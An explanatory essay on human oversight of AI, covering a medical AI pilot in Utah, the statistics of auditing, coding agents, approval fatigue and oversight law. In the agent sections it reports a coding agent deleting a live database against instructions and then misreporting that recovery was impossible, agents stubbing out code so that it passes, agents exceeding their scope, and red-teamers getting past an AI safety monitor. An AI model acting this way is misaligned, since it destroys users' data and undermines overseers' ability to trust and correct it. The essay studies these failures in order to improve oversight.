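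Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend renewing 720, and physicians would want more information about 65 of those. It would refer the other 280, of which 193 would need a physician. By the physicians' judgement, 258 of the 1,000 requests would therefore need a physician or more information, and the system would refer about three-quarters of them. In phase three, the other 65 would normally go straight to the pharmacy.

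Those 65 cases aren't necessarily errors, since doctors also disagree among themselves. According to State of Utah slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, rates the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at worst. It lists no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses.

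A more serious problem is that the reviewing physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, the physician wouldn't see it either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this problem in its May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, which examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The slides list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

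In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The Department of Commerce refused because a physician was reviewing every case. That reason holds for phase one but not for phase three, in which physicians would review only a sample of cases.

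Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient may mention a headache or a rash during a visit to renew a prescription, and the clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, also warned that prescribing without physician input poses serious risks.

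In its proposal, Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the AI's questions may be more thorough than what many patients get now. But none of the pilot's three phases includes a comparison group of patients with ordinary renewals, so the pilot can't show which method is safer. Doctronic also cites its own study, in which its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but that study didn't cover renewals.

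### What 250 clean cases can prove

If a system gets a share p of its cases wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is about 3/n, that chance is about 5%. So if we check n random cases and find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n.

| Random cases checked, all correct | Error rate is below | Errors this still allows in 100,000 cases |
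|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

After 250 renewals without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is still about 1.2%. That rate would be unacceptable for serious errors, so 250 clean cases are weak evidence about rare harms. A system that seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of getting through 250 cases without an error. A single error in 250 would raise the limit to about 1.9%.

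How Utah counts the 250 cases also matters. If it counts 250 patients across all 190 drugs, it will see little more than one renewal per drug on average, so a mistake that affects only one drug would probably not show up. If it counts 250 renewals in each class, the same limit of 1.2% applies to each class.

The rule assumes that the checker notices every error. If the reviewing physicians notice only half, the limit doubles, and 250 cases with no errors found show only that the error rate is below 2.4%. Finding the correct diagnosis can also be slow or expensive. Abràmoff and colleagues needed a specialist reading centre, and the MASAI researchers had to wait two years to learn which cancers the radiologists had missed.

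Auditing a large system takes relatively little work, because the assurance an audit gives depends on how many cases somebody checks and hardly at all on how many the system handles. Checking 3,000 cases gives about the same assurance for 100,000 prescription renewals as for 10 million.

### When patients, equipment or software change

A clean sample is evidence only about conditions like those it came from. Suppose a system is wrong for 5% of patients who take many medicines and 0.5% of other patients. If the first group makes up 5% of patients, the overall error rate is about 0.7%. If the system spreads to clinics where that group makes up 40%, the rate there is 2.3%, with no change to the software. Doctronic's founders are in talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and a sample from Utah wouldn't establish how well the system works in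 those states.

Changes in equipment can matter as much. IDx-DR detected 87% of cases in the clinics, while an almost identical version had detected 97% in a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that newly trained staff took poorer photographs than the experts and that the trial had a stricter reference standard. The company later paired an improved version of the system with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image per eye and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the company's new study of this combination at eight clinics.

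Software is easy to change after it has been tested. The FDA's trial results for IDx-DR applied to a locked version, so it was clear which program they described. In a commentary on Utah's pilot, summarised by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a system after it has been accepted, without facing the same scrutiny again.

The obvious remedy is to start counting errors again after every significant change, and to keep sampling in between. If an update raised the error rate from 0.1% to 2%, a random check of 250 cases would find at least one error more than 99% of the time. But if the rate only doubled to 0.2%, the check would find no errors about 61% of the time, compared with 78% before the update. Detecting an increase that small would take a much larger sample, or reports from patients and pharmacists.

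### Who is liable when no clinician signed

When a doctor carelessly renews a prescription, an injured patient can sue and the licensing board can discipline the doctor. Without a doctor, somebody else has to be responsible for the mistake. The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepted liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It makes sense because the manufacturer can fix a fault for every patient at once, while a family doctor can't read the images well enough to catch one.

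Utah's arrangement is less clear. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, preserves an injured patient's right to seek any legal remedy from the company. Doctronic must protect the state office and licensing division from claims. But the division promises not to discipline a clinician who has no contact with the patient and serves only as the "named prescriber" on an AI renewal. This avoids unfairly punishing someone for a decision they didn't make, but it means the name on the prescription no longer identifies a person who judged the case.

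Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician, so supporters can argue that patients are as well protected as before. Mello disagrees and finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability if a prescribing error injures somebody. Even if a patient can sue, it remains unsettled whether a court should ask what a careful doctor would have done or whether the software was a defective product. The state's slides list changes to the terms and conditions to clarify liability, so officials evidently thought the terms could be clearer.

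An injured patient would also have to prove what happened. The agreement exempts the AI system from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic has to report complaints and adverse health outcomes to the state, but only those it becomes aware of, and a patient who falls ill and goes to a hospital may never tell the company.

Some critics want these questions settled before a system is used with patients. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by TechTarget, wants a licensing system for AI with common standards of readiness, much as states license doctors. A regulator could then suspend a system's licence after a bad audit, but a court would still have to decide who pays for any harm.

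## AI agents that act on a user's behalf

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. It can take on almost any request that someone can put into words, such as fixing a bug or finding a cheaper flight, whereas the retinal test answers one question about one kind of photograph. A language model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and a program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. This continues until the model treats the task as finished or somebody stops it.

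Among everyday systems, the case for human supervision today is strongest for agents, because they lack most of what lets other machines run alone. A driverless metro deals only with its own track, stations and trains, but an agent with access to a computer may encounter any file, website or message. Some of its actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup.

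Engineers also can't list an agent's failures in advance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can write down every sequence of actions beforehand. Testing enough sequences to be confident in an agent costs more than most organisations can afford.

Agents also have no general fail-safe state. Passengers are safe when a lift stops, but an agent that stops after cancelling your old flight and before booking the new one leaves you without a flight.

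Many of the failures are commands that would be fine in other circumstances. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a program's code), and it tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A ban on deleting things would have prevented both mistakes, but it would also have stopped the agent from doing what the users wanted.

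### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, the steps fail independently, and one failure spoils the result. The chance of a correct result after 100 steps is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a check after each step catches and repairs 90% of failures, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and the chance of a correct result rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

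| Steps in the task | No check | Check repairs half of failures | Check repairs 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 37% |

A person or an automatic test can do the check, and the arithmetic is the same either way. But a person who spends 30 seconds on each of 100 steps needs 50 minutes, while many tests run in seconds.

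A single check at the end can do just as well. If it finds and repairs 90% of the spoiled tasks, about 94% of tasks end correctly, with one check instead of 100. A final check comes too late for steps that nobody can undo, so those are worth checking beforehand, and the rest can wait until the end.

Real steps aren't independent. Agents often try another command when one fails, so the 37% estimate is too pessimistic. But an agent that misreads the request at the start can carry out all 100 steps correctly and still produce the wrong thing, and checking the steps one by one won't reveal the mistake.

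The same arithmetic shows why estimates of how long a task an agent can handle may overstate what people can leave it to do. These estimates often use the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, that length is 69 steps. The same agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 22 steps, and 90% of the time on tasks of about 10. If errors are equally likely at every step, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

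### How often people still step in

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported how often its own researchers had to help their AI agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier made these judgements, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

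An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without it, since a researcher may step in after changing their mind. But the figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those that failed despite help. It is better evidence that people still contribute to long tasks than of how much they contribute. It also implies that a large minority of the successful tasks needed no human help.

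By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, so they can't have been watching all of it. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, a developer didn't detect in July 2026 that agents in its test environment had gone beyond their permitted scope until one of the outside targets began tracking the activity.

### A deleted database

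In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code freeze", when nothing was supposed to change, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent wrongly said that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work. He later recovered the data himself.

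Most of the details come from Lemkin's own social media posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

The agent was supposed to get human approval, but this requirement was only an instruction, and nothing stopped the agent from ignoring it. Replit's remedies were closer to a lift's interlocks, because they don't depend on a person noticing a bad command in time. The company automatically separated the databases that developers experiment on from the live ones, improved the tools for restoring old versions, and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

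Lemkin said afterwards that he should have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone. A supervisor who relies on the agent's own report has no independent information about what it did, like an official who is told that a file is high-risk but not why.

### A wrong answer about a fare

Air Canada's chatbot only answered questions, so it did less than an agent. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy ruled out applications after the trip, and the airline refused Moffatt the refund.

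In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its website chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada never explained what kind of program the chatbot was, so the case is weak evidence about the reliability of modern AI.

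The Moffatt case is more useful as an example of who has to check a chatbot's answers. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have found it there. That would have made customers responsible for supervising the chatbot, and the tribunal saw no reason why they should have to check one part of a website against another.

Having staff approve every chatbot reply would have cost far more than an occasional refund. Air Canada could instead have tested the chatbot on common questions and compared its answers with the airline's policies. It could also have corrected the mistake cheaply by paying the C$650.88 difference in fares when Moffatt first complained.

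### A million lines of code in 11 days

Agents can already do very large jobs without a person approving each step, if the job has a reliable test. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, was written mostly in a programming language called Zig. In May 2026 agents rewrote that code in Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The rewrite took 11 days and added just over a million lines of code. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three experienced engineers would have needed about a year.

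Jarred Sumner created Bun and ran the project. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the Claude model he used, so his account is a self-report from someone with an interest in its success. The work went like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for translating Zig into Rust with Claude.
2. He tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.
3. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once.
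4. The agents fixed the code until it compiled, and then until it passed Bun's existing tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor.
5. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and accepted the change.

Nobody could have approved all this line by line, since reading a million lines at 500 an hour takes about 2,000 hours, or a working year. Sumner read a lot of the code, but he mostly watched the process and changed it when it went wrong. In the first few minutes, the copies of Claude were running commands that interfered with each other's work, so he had the instructions changed to ban those commands. Later, some copies replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewing copies to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation. Some tests used so much memory that instructions weren't enough,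 so he had the operating system enforce limits.

The tests did most of the checking that a human reviewer might have done. They existed before the port, didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, and made over a million checks on each of the systems for which Sumner gives figures. They still missed some errors. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and broke afterward, and says the team has fixed them all. One came from an instruction that ran in the developers' debugging version but was missing from the version for users.

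Outside evidence supports parts of Sumner's account. Willison (2026), a software developer, found signs that the copy of Claude Code on his computer ran an unreleased version of Bun, which fits Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already using the rewrite. Prisma, a database company, ran the same script on the old and rewritten versions of Bun. The old version used more and more memory until the system killed it, while the new version's memory use stayed level. Bun has since included the rewrite in version 1.4. None of this evidence measures how much Sumner's supervision contributed, though his interventions suggest that the project would have gone badly without it.

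The Bun project had most of the safeguards that agents usually lack. The old program defined the right answer, the tests could detect most departures from it, and nothing reached ordinary users until Sumner and his team chose to release it. An agent that negotiates with a landlord by e-mail, for example, has no test suite, and the landlord sees its mistakes immediately.

### Approval fatigue

Most coding agents began by asking the user to approve or reject any command that might do damage before running it. Anthropic says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In the company's earlier figures, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

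Users who approve nearly all of an agent's commands may still be reading them. If 999 of every 1,000 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Testing whether users would stop a bad command requires showing them one.

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment where nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with the dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

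Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. An automatic check, in which another AI model examines each action, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check's rate stayed the same.

The automatic check let through 116 dangerous commands, and people rejected only 6 of them. Using both would therefore have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. In the 100-step example, a reviewer who repaired 13.6% of failures would raise the chance of success only from 37% to 42%.

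This is the best measurement of approval fatigue so far, but Anthropic sells the agent and designed the study. The testers were also working on a made-up project, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. Careful users may therefore catch more than the testers did, though the lower stakes don't as easily explain why the testers' catch rate fell during a session.

The automatic check may also do worse in real use than in the study. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%. The check is an AI model from the same company as the agent, so it may overlook the same problems the agent does. Apollo Research, an outside company that Anthropic hired to attack the check, found ways past it. After improvements, the check still missed 7% of Apollo's attacks.

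Many users had already stopped supervising this way, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and small-team customers, but it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of the plan rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently read the plans. Judging whether a plan fits what you want is easier than judging whether the 60th command of the afternoon is safe.

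### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, and they put it in four words: "oversight degrades the overseer". Two of them work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the third at the research institute Data & Society. Their position paper develops Bainbridge's argument about control rooms in several steps:

1. Because nobody can test an agent's behaviour fully in advance, someone has to judge its actions while it works.
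2. That person is usually the user, who is trying to get a job done and has to supervise at the same time.
3. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than the user can read them, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a confident explanation or assuming that code which passes its tests is correct.
4. Over time the user practises the underlying work less, loses skill, and becomes less able to spot errors.
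5. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, they reward whatever tired people approve, such as smooth summaries that are easy to skim. The next version is even harder to supervise.

The evidence for these steps varies in quality. Researchers have measured automation bias, and Anthropic's study also measured a decline over a single session with an agent. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim that supervising agents is mind-numbing partly on complaints published by developers, one of whom wrote of having to "babysit the outputs". These complaints show that some users are bored, but not how many, or how many errors they miss as a result.

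The evidence for lasting harm is less direct. The paper cites, as initial evidence, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with AI differs from supervising an agent, and lower connectivity isn't the same as lost skill. The fall in detection among Polish endoscopists is more relevant, but they were using a tool that marked images. Nobody seems to have tested whether months of supervising agents make people worse at catching agents' errors.

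The fifth step is a conjecture, and the paper presents it as a potential loop. It is plausible because developers train models on human feedback, and a hurried approval looks the same in the data as a careful one. A developer could test it by checking whether the actions that users approve late in long sessions are wrong more often.

### Remedies for overseers

Mitchell and colleagues sort their proposed remedies into six groups:

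| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes at once; software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Employers plant known errors, or look for reviews that get faster while approvals stay constant |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI |
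| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks, and several people sharing long supervision jobs |
| Role design | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving, and has no output targets that reward speed |

The paper collects these ideas from earlier research and doesn't test them on people supervising agents. Decision design has the most support, because the Bun project relied on automatic checks and users scrutinise whole plans much more than single commands. Reviewing a batch of changes works only if someone can still undo them, so an agent should ask before it sends a payment or deletes the only copy of a file.

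Planting errors is easier with AI agents than in a car or an aircraft, because an employer can show a reviewer a fake command without running it, as Anthropic did. The paper warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might use the data to judge their performance. Reviewers might also start looking for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

People use agents to save time, and a user annoyed by the extra questions that friction adds can switch to an agent without them. The paper cites early evidence that users may dislike systems that stop them relying too much on AI. Role design suits companies better than individuals, because someone using an agent at home is both the person who wants the job finished and the only reviewer.

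### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that agents' effects on people are modest and will fade as users learn when to trust them, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. The first point is stronger, because a bad search result does nothing until somebody acts on it. The second relies partly on self-reports, and many users have adapted by turning off approval requests, which Mitchell and colleagues would probably not welcome.

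The second objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but replies that a tired person won't read the explanations, that explanations can mislead, and that no interface can make an employer schedule breaks. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues supports the doubts about explanations, finding that they made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. The paper's reply is less convincing against tools that don't need the user's attention, such as an automatic check that stops 89% of dangerous commands and did far better than the people it replaced.

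The third objection is that supervision will become obsolete as developers learn to align AI systems, which means getting them to reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. They add that training on users' preferences can't replace supervision if users prefer fluent and agreeable answers to correct ones.

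They are right about today's agents. But step-by-step approval can stop being useful before agents are perfect. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad commands and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones reduces errors only if more than about 7% of the commands are bad. A wrongly rejected command can usually just be retried, though, so it can still be worth asking a person about the few commands that could destroy something, provided the agent asks rarely enough that the person reads each request.

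## What human-oversight laws are for and what they require

Users of coding agents approve almost every command, and in Anthropic's test 86% of them let a dangerous one through. Lawmakers may still have reason to require human supervision where reviewers spoil more decisions than they fix, because supervisors can serve purposes other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists nine roles for a person beside a machine. Correcting mistakes is one. Others include taking responsibility, treating the people affected with respect, slowing the process down, and simply keeping a human in a job. According to Crick's summary of their argument in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), what matters is what the person is expected and able to do.

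Four reasons could justify supervising a machine that is more accurate than any supervisor: someone should be accountable for harm, people should be able to contest decisions about them, some judgements may belong to humans, and people must keep the power to withdraw a system.

### Answering for harm

A machine can't pay damages, lose a licence or feel ashamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". The manufacturer can't predict what the machine will do once it has learned from experience, and the operator can't control it, so it seems unfair to blame either. One way to close the gap is to have a person approve each decision.

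That approval closes the gap only if the person could have decided otherwise for good reasons. Crick outlines two conditions for meaningful human control that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018. A system should respond to the reasons that matter to people, and its behaviour should be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. A manager who puts a benefits program into service can meet the second condition without seeing any cases, if she understands what the program does. Cigna's doctors, who signed refusals in seconds, didn't meet it.

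An organisation can also compensate thousands of people and repair the software, which a reviewer can't. The best objection to relying on organisations is that everyone inside one can blame somebody else. After Robodebt, individuals were held accountable only very slowly.

British banking rules can hold managers responsible for failures without requiring them to approve individual transactions. Since 2016 banks have had to name a senior manager for each important area of the business, and regulators can fine managers who don't take reasonable steps to prevent failures. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. A regulator later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not properly supervising the outsourced work behind the move.

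### Contesting a decision

In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. The court reasoned that a person who loses welfare by mistake may have nothing to live on while they contest the decision. This is a strong form of the argument for contestability because it concerns when people can appeal as well as whether they can. Even a successful appeal can come too late to stop someone from losing their home.

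But the hearing was for people who asked for one. If an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, a five-minute review of each takes about 8,300 hours. If 3% of people object and a person spends half an hour on each objection, the reviews take 1,500 hours, and each objector gets six times as much attention. Objectors also bring information that wasn't in the file, which is what reviewers most often lack.

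The arithmetic leaves out everyone who should have objected but didn't. People can't contest a decision they don't know about, and the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) points out that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. To contest a decision, people need notice of it, the reasons for it, and somebody with the power to change it. When a mistaken decision would take away a person's income, the agency must also wait before acting and must not treat silence as an admission, which Michigan did. These safeguards don't require a person to review the other 97,000 cases.

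### Judgements that only people should make

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not do some things even if they can. His examples included the work of judges and psychiatrists. His argument doesn't depend on error rates, so it would still apply if machines became more accurate.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) gave this view a clearer basis in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should also be subject to judgement. A judge who sends someone to prison could one day stand trial under the same law, and knows what prison would mean. A program can't be in that position, however good its predictions are.

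I think this is the only one of the four purposes that requires a person in every case. It also requires much more than a signature, because a judge who copies a score hasn't judged anyone. French law has contained a rule like this since 1978. A court may not base a decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate their personality.

Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, replies that people would be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one that someone has tested for accuracy and fairness. This is persuasive for a loan or a parking fine, where few people want the person deciding to understand them, but less so for a criminal sentence, where the judge assigns blame as well as predicting behaviour. Even then, a defendant facing an extra year in prison because the judge is tired might reasonably prefer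 the program. Those who defend human decisions on grounds of dignity have to explain why that preference shouldn't count.

### Keeping the power to withdraw a system

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues, ranks AI agents by how much control the user gives up. The highest level consists of agents that write and run their own code without fixed limits. The paper argues that risks to people grow with each level and that developers should not build the highest. It cites a 1980 incident in which American warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and officers caught the error by checking other sensors.

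The case shows the value of independent information and of the power to disregard a machine, but not that somebody should approve every step an agent takes. The paper doesn't recommend that either, and favours systems in which people keep some control. One objection is that autonomy may be the wrong thing to limit. The agents that rewrote Bun had a lot of freedom, but they couldn't release anything to users. An agent with much less freedom but with access to a live database could do more harm.

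Governments have taken up the same idea. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls it a core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His first proposed safeguard is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. This safeguard fits a human on the loop or in command better than a human in the loop.

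An organisation can lose the power to withdraw a system without formally giving it up. If a hospital dismisses the staff who did a job by hand, or the remaining staff forget how, it can still switch off the software but can no longer do the job without it. A rule to protect this power could therefore require the organisation to run without the system for a few days each year, which would also show how much skill the staff have lost.

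### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, and it is weaker than its reputation. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* obliges the companies that develop high-risk systems, which the Act calls providers, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. They have to enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

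- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These requirements list what people must be able to do, so a provider could meet most of them with a system that nobody overrides for a year. The requirement for a safe halt also depends on the system having a safe way to stop, which is true of a lift but often not of an AI agent.

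Only the fifth paragraph requires people to confirm each result. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by camera. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to police, migration and border authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, though a false match can do great harm in those settings.

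Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). It doesn't list time, although time might count as support. A reviewer with a medical degree and full authority who has to check 500 files a day could technically meet these requirements, but a regulator could hardly call that oversight effective.

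The rule on automation bias has attracted particular criticism. Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers, although the causes include the design of the system and the conditions in which people use it. Providers can put a warning in the manual, but they don't control working conditions such as the caseload at a benefits office.

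None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is August 2028. There is no enforcement record yet, so claims about how well Article 14 works are predictions.

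### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

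The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations an incentive to add an employee who just clicks "approve". They can then claim that the article no longer applies and so avoid the duty to offer human intervention. This could leave people with fewer rights than if no one had reviewed the decision.

The EU's highest court closed part of this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms and withheld the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. If the court had accepted this, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank wouldn't have been able to. The court instead held that producing the score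 is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

The SCHUFA judgment matters beyond credit because the court considered how much a score influenced a decision instead of who signed it. Prison staff in Catalonia almost always agree with their risk tool, so a lawyer could use the court's reasoning to argue that the tool makes the decisions. But agreement alone doesn't prove that staff rely on the tool, since they might have reached the same conclusions without it.

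Regulators can impose large fines for violations. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, almost 2% of its worldwide turnover, over automatic suspensions of drivers, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber's system suspended drivers if it suspected fraud or customers rated them poorly, and permanently closed the accounts of those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. The National Law Review, which describes the case without naming the company, reports that 171 people had complained and that no human had assessed the deactivations.

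Uber could probably have kept much of its automation, since nobody needs to approve the calculation of an average rating. But a driver whose passengers mark him down for his accent, or for a traffic jam, can't correct that average, and he loses his income while he tries. A regulator applying the *Goldberg* principle would want Uber to hear the driver before closing the account. Suspected fraud is harder because waiting could let it continue. In those cases, a short suspension with a quick hearing might be fairer to everyone.

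### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes took effect on 5 February 2026, lifted the general ban on making significant decisions automatically. Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026) explains that organisations may now do so if they tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and challenge the result, and provide human intervention on request. The ban remains for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

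The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so adding a token reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from the rules. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has applied this to hiring. According to Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026), the ICO examined evidence from more than 30 employers and found that many didn't realise they were making automated decisions. If a manager sees only the candidates shortlisted by software, and lacks the time, information or authority to change the list, the ICO considers the software to have made the decision.

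This is a sensible reading, but it doesn't require a person to read every rejected application. An employer can either involve a person properly or admit that the process is automatic and provide the safeguards. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) adds that the ICO expects employers who automate hiring to check for bias every month, which is a way of supervising the whole system. The ICO's guidance on this was still a draft in spring 2026. A code of practice that courts must take into account isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*.

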